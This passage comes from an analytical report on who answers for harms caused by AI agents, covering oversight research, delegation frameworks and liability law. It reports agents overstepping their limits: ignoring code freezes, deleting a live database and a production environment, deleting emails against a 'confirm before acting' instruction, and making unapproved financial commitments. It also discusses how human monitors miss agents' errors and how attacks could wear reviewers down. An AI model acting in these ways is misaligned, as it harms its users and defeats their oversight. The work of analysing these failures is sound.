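| Replit | One database for draft and live versions; the agent's access to it; no enforceable freeze | How its own product worked, and that an agent could run destructive commands |
| Lemkin | To build with real data; to order a freeze | That the agent kept changing code during freezes; with some checking, that the database was shared |
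| AWS engineers | To let Kiro make changes without intervening | That an agent with these permissions could delete a live system, if they knew what the permissions were |
| Whoever configured the AWS role | The engineer's permissions | What the role allowed |
| Those who set AWS's access rules | No compulsory peer review for production access until afterwards | That any person or tool with this access could make a destructive mistake |
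| Kiro's makers at Amazon | That Kiro asks for authorisation by default | How Kiro behaves when it has broad permissions |

There was no responsibility gap in the Replit case. Replit could have foreseen that an agent with access to live data might destroy some of it, even if nobody could have predicted when, and separating draft and live databases is an old precaution in software. Replit fixed the problem quickly, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

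Lemkin's share of the responsibility is smaller and harder to judge. SaaStr asks "Our fault?" and explains that nobody there had imagined that the two databases were one. Another customer discovered this by testing a draft and finding the new test user in the live data, according to *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, an undated thread on Replit's user forum. Lemkin could have run the same test, but Replit was selling to people who don't know that they need to. If he had already seen the agent ignore a freeze, though, he had some reason to stop trusting it with real records.

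According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions now use a separate development database. In September 2025, Replit (2025) also introduced four autonomy levels that let customers choose how much the agent decides, from Low, at which it only carries out a task list, to Max, at which it plans for itself. Others can trace responsibility to a customer's choice of Max, provided that Replit has explained what could go wrong.

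Amazon and the employees who spoke to the Financial Times disagree about the Kiro outage, but under either account someone is responsible. Amazon attributes it to user error, which would mean a person had enough control to make the error. The employees describe it as entirely foreseeable, which would mean people knew enough to prevent it.

"User error, not AI" is still a poor explanation, because both contributed. The misconfigured role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro chose a plan that involved deleting it. A human engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but might well have looked for a less drastic repair. The "user" was also an Amazon employee using an Amazon tool under Amazon's access rules. Blaming that employee alone leaves out whoever configured the role and whoever decided that one person's access was enough. Amazon has since made peer review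 compulsory for production access, so it evidently thinks the rules needed changing too.

This makes the outage a case of many hands, and outsiders can't divide the blame because Amazon didn't say in its statement whether anyone approved the deletion. If the engineer read Kiro's plan and agreed to it, much of the blame is the engineer's, but if the permissions let Kiro proceed without asking, more of it belongs to the people who set them. Amazon presumably has records that would show which happened.

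The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury uses the term "moral outsourcing" for blaming technology, rather than the people who made or used it, for harm. The software firm does this when it says the purchasing agent acted on its own. Amazon did the reverse and defended its technology by blaming a user. It had a commercial reason to, since it also sells such tools.

A similar dispute followed outages on Amazon's shopping site in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says that only one of the outages involved AI tools, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but said its own systems had let the error spread too far.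 Its explanation doesn't mention who should have updated the wiki.

### Who answers for the purchase

On Matthias's view, nobody on the company's side is to blame for the 100,000 dollars, because the manager could not have learned from any manual which supplier the agent would choose. Matthias could still fault the software firm for hiding a known danger. Sparrow's argument would excuse the manager only if the agent had chosen its own goals, which it hadn't.

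If foreseeing the kind of failure is enough for blame, the manager bears some, because she gave the agent a company account and said nothing about new suppliers. The laboratory bears some if it knew that convincing websites fooled its model and didn't warn the firm, and the firm bears some if it knew and didn't warn the company. Tracing responsibility also leads to whoever decided that the agent could pay any amount to anyone without approval. A limit of 5,000 dollars on the first payment to a new supplier would have cut the loss by 95%.

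On Goetze's view, the firm would also owe the company an explanation and some help, even if it had done everything right. For Tigard, that explanation and help, along with correcting the agent, could be all the responsibility there is in this case. Danaher's argument for welcoming responsibility gaps doesn't apply, because buying parts doesn't involve a tragic choice.

The manager and the software firm therefore probably share most of the blame on the company's side, and the laboratory's share depends on what it knew and disclosed. There would be a true gap in responsibility only if the laboratory had tested the model against fake suppliers and published the results, the firm had passed on the warning and limited payments, and the manager had set a sensible rule for new suppliers, which the agent followed. The fraud would also have to be good enough to fool an experienced buyer. Only the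 fraudster would then deserve blame, just as if a careful human buyer had signed the contract.

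## What a human supervisor can answer for

After losing 100,000 dollars to a fraudulent supplier, the company in the purchasing example would probably insist that a person approve the agent's payments. Suppose the software firm adds this checkpoint. About 80 times a day, the agent sends the purchasing manager a supplier's name and an amount, with buttons to approve or refuse. In the third week, she approves a payment to another fraudster. The log shows her approval, so the company has an obvious person to blame. Whether she deserves the blame depends on what she could have known and done when she approved the payment.

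### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a person who works with an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had only limited control. She calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to shield the driver from the full force of the impact. In her analogy, the human protects the machine by absorbing the blame.

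One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. The plane's computers normally kept pilots from stalling it, or flying at so steep an angle that the wings lose lift. Then ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected and the plane switched to a mode without this protection. One of the junior pilots pulled back on the stick and raised the nose, although pilots recover from a stall by lowering it.

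The plane's design made the mistake harder to correct. The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and at one point one of them was pushing forward while the other pulled back. At very steep angles the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

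The French investigators' report covered the crew's errors, their training and the feedback the plane gave them. Elish found that American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane. Certification rules are similarly biased, because they count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

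Elish writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, and she doesn't claim they did nothing wrong. She objects that the blame fell on them and mostly missed the people who had designed the controls and set the rules for the handover.

She also gives a case where this didn't happen. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The only sign the technicians had was that patients felt pain, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the press reported the accidents. The purchasing manager is more exposed to blame than those technicians were, because she could have stopped the payment by pressing a button.

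### Information, time and a refusal that works

Medsker and Virmani, who object to calling agents "autonomous", argue that real oversight requires the supervisor to have information about why the agent proposes an action, time to assess it, and a power to refuse that is built into the system.

The manager had only a name and an amount. The agent could have added its reasons, but a model's account of its own reasoning may be false. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. She most needed evidence about the payment itself, such as when the supplier was registered and whether the bank account was in its name.

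A complete record of the agent's work would not have been much better. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a system in which five agents worked together to find which two American presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking the answer would have meant reading a 7,230-word log. Passi and Singh also studied a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used only one fly's data. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check, and the scientists noticed the mistake only when they reviewed the method.

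Time is easier to measure. If a proper check takes five minutes, 80 requests take nearly seven hours. If the company expects the manager to spend an hour a day on approvals, she has 45 seconds for each one. A company that sets this workload has decided that she won't check most payments, even if her job description requires her to.

A supervisor's power to refuse an action has to work even when the agent doesn't cooperate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. No software enforced her instruction. Overly broad permissions, which Amazon blamed for the Kiro outage, can defeat the supervisor's power in the same way.

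The person must also have a realistic option to refuse. If the manager's boss complains about every late order, she will hesitate to use the button. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only if they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise it needs.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate over autonomous weapons. One philosophical account of it adapts Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control and sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the behaviour of the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them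 responsible for those effects.

A system can produce good results for a while even when it relies on the wrong cues. An image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it was relying on snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A purchasing agent that judges suppliers' honesty by how well made their websites are has the same fault. If the manager sees only the same websites, her approval won't correct it.

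Tracing can fail even when everyone involved knows something useful. Suppose the software firm's engineers know that a convincing website can fool the model, but assume that the customer will catch such cases. The manager knows that she will get the blame for a bad payment, but assumes that the software has vetted the supplier. Nobody both knows about the weakness and expects to answer for the result, so the condition fails. Giving the manager an approval button doesn't help unless the engineers also tell her about the weakness. A moral crumple zone is often someone like this manager, who can expect the blame but was never able to understand the risk.

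Medsker and Virmani's requirements concern the supervisor's situation when a decision comes up, whereas tracking and tracing can both be satisfied with nobody watching. If the company had tested the agent on doubtful suppliers, understood how often it failed and capped its payments at 500 dollars, the agent could have been under meaningful human control while everyone slept. But tracing doesn't require the person who understands the system to be able to stop it. A commander might understand a targeting system thoroughly and still have only ten seconds to judge whether it has found the right truck.

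Tracking and tracing are more useful for judging the decision to deploy an agent, while Medsker and Virmani's requirements are more useful for judging a particular approval. The manager could be to blame for either decision without being to blame for the other. If she gave the agent access to the bank without asking about its weaknesses, she can answer for that choice even if no one could have assessed 80 payments a day.

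### How well people catch an agent's errors

Even a supervisor who has information, time and a working veto may miss a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how confident they felt.

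Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem. Others had evidence of the defect but misread it. A log showing that a supervisor opened the files and ran some tests is therefore poor evidence that they assessed the work.

In earlier interviews, several of 12 regular AI users said they became less attentive after the AI had repeatedly done well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This makes some sense, because checking work that is nearly always right seems like a waste of time. But a supervisor may therefore be least attentive when a reliable agent makes a serious mistake.

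Better displays can help supervisors find an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. When the display listed the agent's steps and summarised them along the way, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors.

Yan measured how often people approve agent actions they did not ask for. In the study, 113 participants without professional software backgrounds each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond the user's original request. One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model reviewed each action automatically. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing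 information, deleting things and reading private information.

About 40% of the overreaching actions went through when people decided on every action, compared with about 46% under automated review and 60% when people had set their own rules. All of them would have gone through without any control, so approval helped. But about 40% is still a lot for a safeguard that interrupts someone 18 times a day.

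Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. An agent might suggest something its user hadn't asked for but was happy to have, and nobody in a simulation loses real money. The results also don't show how often a purchasing manager would approve a fraudulent payment. But they suggest that one wrong approval is weak evidence that the approver was unusually careless, because many people in the same position would have approved it too.

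If the manager approved all 80 requests in two minutes without opening any of them, she has more to answer for, unless that was the only way to get through them. Either way, the company bears some of the responsibility. Reed and colleagues hold that regulated firms must counter rubber-stamping through training and the way they organise the work. A company that knows its approvers miss many errors, and still relies on them as its only protection, can't reasonably hold the approver responsible for the whole loss.

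### DeepMind's proposal for delegation

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a framework for people and AI agents that pass tasks to one another. They draw on what organisations learned about supervising delegated work long before they had AI agents. The proposal, published in February 2026, reports no experiments.

They take the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For AI agents, it is the number a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The number depends on the task because routine and inexpensive tasks need less attention than critical ones. By the figures above, the purchasing manager's span of control is less than one agent.

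An "authority gradient" is a large difference in experience, capability or status that makes people communicate badly. The term comes from aviation, where a captain may assume a junior pilot knows something and leave it out of an instruction, or the junior pilot may notice a mistake and be afraid to mention it. An agent may likewise fail to challenge a bad instruction because its training has made it too agreeable. The gradient can also run the other way, when a manager assumes a very capable agent must have a good reason for what it proposes.

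Tomašev and colleagues use this idea inconsistently. They describe steep gradients as a cause of errors, but elsewhere recommend "steeper authority gradients" for irreversible tasks. They presumably mean that a person should control such tasks more firmly, which is sensible. But firmer control shouldn't make the agent less likely to object, because an objection is most valuable just before an irreversible step.

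The "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. Tomašev and colleagues say that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current agents, which comply with anything that doesn't trigger a prohibition. If no rule forbids paying a supplier whom nobody has checked, the agent pays. Human supervisors develop such a zone too, which may explain the approvals in Yan's study.

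Their remedy is to add friction, for example by asking the supervisor to write down a reason before approving. Because too much friction causes alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to constant warnings, they would add it only when a task is uncertain or important. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), other work at Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

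How the framework responds to a failure depends largely on whether the failed step can be undone. If an agent drafts a bad email, the system can automatically give the task to another agent. If the step is important and irreversible, such as a financial trade or the deletion of a database, the system should stop or call a person. The purchasing manager would then get fewer requests about price comparisons and draft orders, and have more time for first payments to new suppliers.

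### What passes to the agent

Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as including a "transfer of authority, responsibility, accountability", and the recipient may be an AI agent. Their framework gives the agent a role with boundaries, a duty to check any work it passes on, and consequences if it fails. The agent might lose reputation, which would reduce its future work and permissions, or forfeit money deposited as a bond before the task began. None of this transfers the manager's moral responsibility to the software, although the definition could be read that way.

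None of this requires the agent to be a moral agent. A simple program could have a reputation score and a deposit, and lose both after a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues describe current agents as severely lacking in the capacity for moral decisions. In their framework, responsibility is a role combined with a rule about who bears a loss. If the agent forfeits its deposit, the loss falls on whoever provided the money.

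"Transfer" is also a misleading word for what happens to the manager's responsibility. When she assigns supplier vetting to the agent, she no longer has to do it herself, but she still has to answer for assigning it to this agent with these limits. Tomašev and colleagues seem to accept something like this, because they warn, citing Elish, against putting people without meaningful control into a chain of delegation merely to absorb liability.

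### When A delegates to B and B to C

The framework is most useful where several agents are involved. Suppose that the purchasing agent, A, asks a vetting agent, B, run by another company, to check a new supplier. B asks a third company's agent, C, to search the company register. The framework would handle the task as follows:

1. A gives B permission to read the supplier's file, but not to use the bank account. B gives C only what it needs for the search.
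2. C finds a company with a nearly identical name and reports that the supplier is registered.
3. B checks C's result, signs a statement that it has done so, and sends this to A with its own report.
4. A checks B's work and B's statement about C. It doesn't inspect C directly, because it has no contract with C.
5. A pays, and the supplier turns out to be fraudulent. A's side claims the loss from B's side, which can then claim from C's.

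B can't escape its obligation by blaming C. Similarly, a builder must often repair a leaking roof even if a subcontractor laid the tiles. Holding B responsible gives the purchasing company one party to pursue, so it doesn't have to investigate firms it has never heard of.

The signatures prove who vouched for a result but don't prove that it was true. If C is wrong about five suppliers in 100 and B catches four of those errors, one reaches A. If B signs without checking, all five reach A with valid signatures. Each agent may also stay within its zone of indifference, because C was asked only for a matching company, B only for a report on the search, and A only to buy parts.

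Tomašev and colleagues accept that nobody can reasonably expect a user to audit every agent far down such a chain. They propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything done below it or stop and ask the human for new authority. Accepting liability protects the company only if B's operator has enough money or insurance to pay, while stopping to ask sends another request to the manager, who already has too many.

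The manager can't fairly answer for C's search, which she never saw. She can answer for letting A use other agents, if she made that choice, and for relying on a vetting service without asking who was responsible for it.

### Approval in advance

One objection to supervising agents this closely is that, as Passi and Singh put it, agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. A manager who spends seven hours a day approving an agent's purchases gains little by delegating them.

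But a person can approve a whole class of actions before the agent starts. The manager might let it pay existing suppliers up to 5,000 dollars without asking, require it to ask before paying anyone new, and forbid any payment above 50,000 dollars. Tomašev and colleagues propose standing permissions like these for routine, reversible tasks. For high-stakes tasks, they propose temporary permissions, with human approval where appropriate. OpenAI's Operator agent already has similar limits. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, it asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines high-risk tasks.

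Yan's results are a serious problem for this reply, because the group that set rules in advance blocked the least overreach. Its participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. When the requests came, they approved about 67% of the overreach, compared with about 40% in the group that decided on every action. "Allow" rules let through only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

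This is evidence against the rules people wrote more than against approval in advance. Each participant could set only one rule for all spending, so someone who wanted the agent to buy groceries but not a television had little choice but to pick "ask". Limits on amounts and recipients would have let participants decide more cases beforehand. But Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show that finer rules would have worked better.

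Rules also depend on software that recognises which actions they cover. A "never delete" rule fails if the software doesn't recognise a deletion. In a separate test, Yan had a model classify 100 unfamiliar software tools by what they could do, based on their names and descriptions. It identified the main action correctly for 90 of them, but its full set of labels matched the human reviewers' for only 69. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so these figures aren't typical.

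Approving a class of actions makes someone responsible for a different decision than approving a single payment does. What the manager answers for under her three rules depends on how the loss occurs.

| What goes wrong | What the manager answers for |
|---|---|
| The agent pays an existing supplier 4,000 dollars for parts it didn't need | Her decision that orders of this size needed no check |
| A fraudster emails new bank details for an existing supplier, and the agent pays 4,000 dollars | Failing to exclude changed bank details, if she should have known of the risk |
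| The software mistakes a new supplier for an existing one and doesn't ask her | Little, unless she knew that it made such mistakes; the software firm has more to explain |
| The agent asks about a new supplier and she approves | Her assessment of that supplier, as far as she had evidence, time and a working refusal |

She didn't assess the individual payments in the first two cases, and nobody should blame her as if she had. But she can explain why that class of payments seemed safe, what she knew about the agent's record, and why she set the limit at $5,000. If those reasons were good, a loss within the limit may be a cost the company accepted.

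Approving in advance also doesn't remove the need to watch the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so testing before deployment can't cover them all and people must also assess its conduct while it runs. The manager's rules would need to flag unusual cases for her, such as an existing supplier that sends ten invoices in one night, each just under the limit.

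Her approval should also have an end date, because she based it on what she knew about one model with one set of tools, and the software firm may replace either. If the firm tells her about the change and she leaves the rules as they were, she answers for that decision too. If it doesn't tell her, the firm must explain why it let the agent keep acting on permission she gave for a different system.

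## How the law divides liability among users, deployers and developers

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking flights after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot said customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy, explained on another page of its website, didn't allow applications after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't refund the difference.

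In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". (News reports later attributed the "separate legal entity" phrase to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase.) He answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

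The airline's argument would have been no better if a person had given the advice, since employers are normally liable for what their staff tell customers. Rivers could therefore apply the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation without a theory of what chatbots are. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 for the difference in fares, 36.14 in interest and 125 in fees.

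In a message to a mailing list for private lawyers, Hedley (2024) called *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. That's fair, and the analysis was superficial partly because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. Air Canada was also the only defendant, so Rivers, the tribunal member, did not have to decide whether an outside firm that built such a chatbot should share the cost.

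### A defence that California has abolished

Air Canada could not use that argument in a California court today. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" alleged by the claimant. If the company in the purchasing example sued the software firm, the firm could not argue in its defense that the agent had chosen the fraudulent supplier on its own.

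The firm could still use any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence of other people's comparative fault, meaning how far each party's carelessness contributed to the loss. It might argue that the manager would have approved the payment anyway, that nobody could have expected this fraud to work on the agent, or that the company was careless to set no limits.

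Legislators added these exceptions late. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. In June 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee responded in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that the bill only stopped defendants from asserting that AI caused the harm on its own. Claimants would still have to prove their whole case, and defendants could still rebut it.

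TechNet had also warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability, or liability without fault. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that the bill did not change the basis for liability and removed a theoretical defence that nobody appeared to have used in California. Senators amended the bill that September anyway to clarify which defences and evidence remained, according to a later California Legislature analysis. The final text protects evidence on the three subjects the opponents had listed.

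The amendment makes the law fairer but leaves courts with an awkward distinction to make. The Assembly committee had quoted colleagues who expected defendants to argue that an AI system acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose", but the enacted law expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. A firm that can't blame the agent's autonomy may therefore argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, and a judge will have to decide whether that is the same defence reworded. The agent's autonomy shouldn't count as evidence that its conduct was unforeseeable. If anything, a firm that sells a system for its ability to find its own methods should expect some of them to be surprising.

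As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a ruling that applies the statute. The statute removes a defense but creates no new right to sue, so a claimant still needs an existing ground for liability.

### Negligence

According to a California Legislature bill analysis, someone who sues for negligence under California law must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. The careless party is liable, and that could be the laboratory, the software firm or the company using the agent.

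One test of carelessness, named after the American judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected cost of the harm it would prevent. Suppose the company deals with 50 new suppliers a year, one in a thousand is fraudulent, and each fraud costs 100,000 dollars. The expected loss is 50 × 0.001 × 100,000, or 5,000 dollars a year. If checking every new supplier by hand would catch half the frauds, it would save 2,500 dollars a year on average. Skipping the check is careless if the check costs 1,000 dollars a year, but not if it costs 4,000. So in theory, negligence law gives people a reason to take precautions that are worth their cost, and no reason to take others.

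The claimant has to prove all this. Herbosch (2025) points out in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that victims know much less than developers about how a system performs, and may be unable to tell whether a harmful output came from careless development or was an error that even a good system sometimes makes.

Causation is especially hard to prove. Courts usually ask whether the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the loss. If a check would have had a 60% chance of stopping this payment, the company recovers the full $100,000, but if the chance was 40%, it recovers nothing. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, which multiplies the loss by the probability that carelessness caused it. The company would then recover $60,000 in the first case and $40,000 in the second. The rule would also give developers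 a reason to take precautions that are each less than 50% likely to prevent a loss, since they would otherwise owe nothing for omitting them.

The purchasing company faces a further obstacle because it lost only money. American courts often reject negligence claims between businesses for purely financial losses and expect them to rely on their contracts. The company's contract with the software firm may cap the firm's liability at a year's fees, and the company probably has no contract with the laboratory.

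### Risky agents without intentions

Some claims depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. For example, an American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A company could escape such claims by using an AI system, if the system has no intentions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts either presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ignore intentions and apply an external standard, such as reasonable care. Under both approaches, any liability would fall on the people and companies that design or use the program.

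Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that when the law considers a defendant's state of mind, it often does so to avoid scaring people out of lawful speech and action. An AI program doesn't fear lawsuits, so they see no reason to give it the same protection. But the companies that would pay can be scared, and might make their models refuse lawful requests. A negligence standard reduces this risk because a company that took reasonable care wouldn't have to pay for every false statement.

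Ayres and Balkin also hold that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with an AI agent. If a competent human buyer would have checked the supplier's registration, the company couldn't excuse its agent's failure to check by showing that most AI purchasing agents don't check either. Their discussion of defamation shows that this principle needs some adjustment. They think courts should compare a language model to a defectively designed product rather than to a negligent journalist, because it doesn't research its subject as a journalist does. A purchasing agent can research a supplier, so the human comparison suits it better.

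### Employees and contractors

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Suppose the purchasing agent told other buyers, falsely and without checking, that the old supplier was about to go bankrupt. If courts treated the agent like an employee, the supplier would have to prove that the message amounted to defamation and was part of the agent's work, but not that anyone at the company had been careless. The company would have a reason to choose its agents well and to keep them away from tasks where the likely harm exceeds the benefit.

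An employer's liability has limits. If a delivery driver hits someone on what lawyers call a detour, such as a stop for coffee, the employer still pays. The employer normally doesn't pay if the driver was on a "frolic", such as a weekend trip to the coast in the van.

A client who specifies a result and leaves the methods to an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that someone who gives an AI agent a broad goal resembles such a client, so liability for harmful methods should pass to the developer or deployer who equipped the agent without adequate limits. If the agent abandons the user's goal altogether, Yao treats it as being on a frolic and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

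Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to answer four questions about the harmful step. For the purchase, the answers would be roughly these:

1. **Had a person set an overall goal?** Yes, to keep parts in stock and costs down.
2. **Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harm?** Yes, since the agent was looking for cheaper parts.
3. **Was the step within the agent's permissions?** It had access to the bank account, but nobody had said whether it could pay new suppliers.
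4. **Did it do something high-risk without asking for confirmation?** Yes, it paid a stranger 100,000 dollars.

The agent was therefore still pursuing the company's goal, but in a way nobody had approved. Yao would hold the software firm mainly liable if the firm had provided no spending cap or approval step. Yao would also reduce the company's compensation if the company had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to pay.

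The comparison with contractors has a serious weakness, because the client can be excused partly because the contractor can be sued, and an AI agent has no money to pay damages. Yao would make the developer or deployer liable instead. Users could still benefit from giving vague instructions, because the less they control an agent's methods, the more they resemble a contractor's client. Reducing the compensation of careless users limits this problem when the user sues, but it doesn't help an outsider such as the old supplier. The employer comparison is better for outsiders, because the company chose to use the agent and benefits from its work, and it can try to recover the money from the software firm afterwards.

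### Contracts an agent makes

The law of agency also governs when one party can bind another to a contract. In the example, suppose the new supplier is honest but the agent has agreed to pay $100,000 for parts worth $60,000. The supplier wants its money, and the company says it never agreed to the price.

The supplier has to show that the agent had authority. Actual authority comes from what the company told or implicitly allowed the agent to do. Apparent authority comes from what the company's conduct led the supplier reasonably to believe. If the company gave the agent an email address, a way to sign contracts and a bank account, that belief is fairly reasonable. Ayres and Balkin would not let the company object that it didn't know what the agent was doing. They cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" their actions.

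American agency law doesn't treat software as a full legal agent, so courts have to apply its rules by analogy. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's guide, says that how the rules apply to consumers' agents will probably depend on what authority the consumers delegated, how they set up the agent and what confirmations it required. It also warns that the law is unsettled on whether an agent's user has received notice of a website's terms and agreed to them.

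Yao describes a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about 31,000 dollars. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

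Yao reasonably argues that a request for meetings shouldn't authorise a five-figure commitment. If so, the agent lacked actual authority. The businessman on the other side might still argue it had apparent authority, if Heyneman had done something to make the offer look like his. If that argument succeeded, Heyneman would owe the money and would have to recover it from whoever built or sold the agent.

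Agency law thus makes the company pay for bad bargains, and gives it a reason to set spending limits and tell suppliers about them. The law helps very little with the fraud, because the company could cancel a contract it was tricked into, but the fraudster would still have the $100,000.

### Defective products

Product liability makes the producer pay for harm caused by a defect, and what the claimant must prove depends on the kind of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it was made incorrectly, for example with a faulty sensor, and the producer is liable however careful it was. A product has a design defect if the producer could reasonably have made the whole line safer. Courts commonly decide this by weighing risks against benefits. Producers can also be liable for failing to warn users of a danger.

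Herbosch explains that most bad outputs come from how developers train a model, so courts usually treat them as design defects. The claimant then needs much the same evidence as in a negligence case. He suggests treating poor training data as equivalent to a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer liable even if it was careful. This would help claimants where the data were plainly wrong or biased, but it would be hard to apply to the purchasing agent, which may have been trained on good data and still relied on a convincing website.

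The company would have a stronger case against the product built around the model. A cheap and obvious alternative design was available, because the software firm could have required approval for every new supplier unless the customer switched the requirement off. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would make developers build in such approval checks before high-risk actions and show how uncertain an agent's recommendations are. Developers would also have to check during long tasks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. If the records were missing, a court could presume that they would have hurt the case of the party that controlled them. Rivers did something similar in *Moffatt* when he accepted Moffatt's figure of 380 dollars for each flight because Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare had been.

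Herbosch argues that developers should pay for harm because they can usually prevent it most cheaply. A developer can protect every customer by fixing a weakness once, and it can spread the cost through its prices. But he would hold users responsible when they understand a risk and ignore it, like a doctor who treats a patient solely on a chatbot's advice. This rule gives developers a reason to publish their systems' weaknesses. It shouldn't let them warn users instead of fixing a problem, and Ayres and Balkin point out that a warning doesn't excuse careless design.

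Like negligence, product liability often doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the fraud would be a poor test case for either. A good test case would be an agent that injured someone by opening the wrong valve in a factory.

### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, the defendant must pay if the claimant proves the harm and what caused it, even if the defendant took reasonable care. The law already applies this rule to some products, to owners of dangerous animals and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

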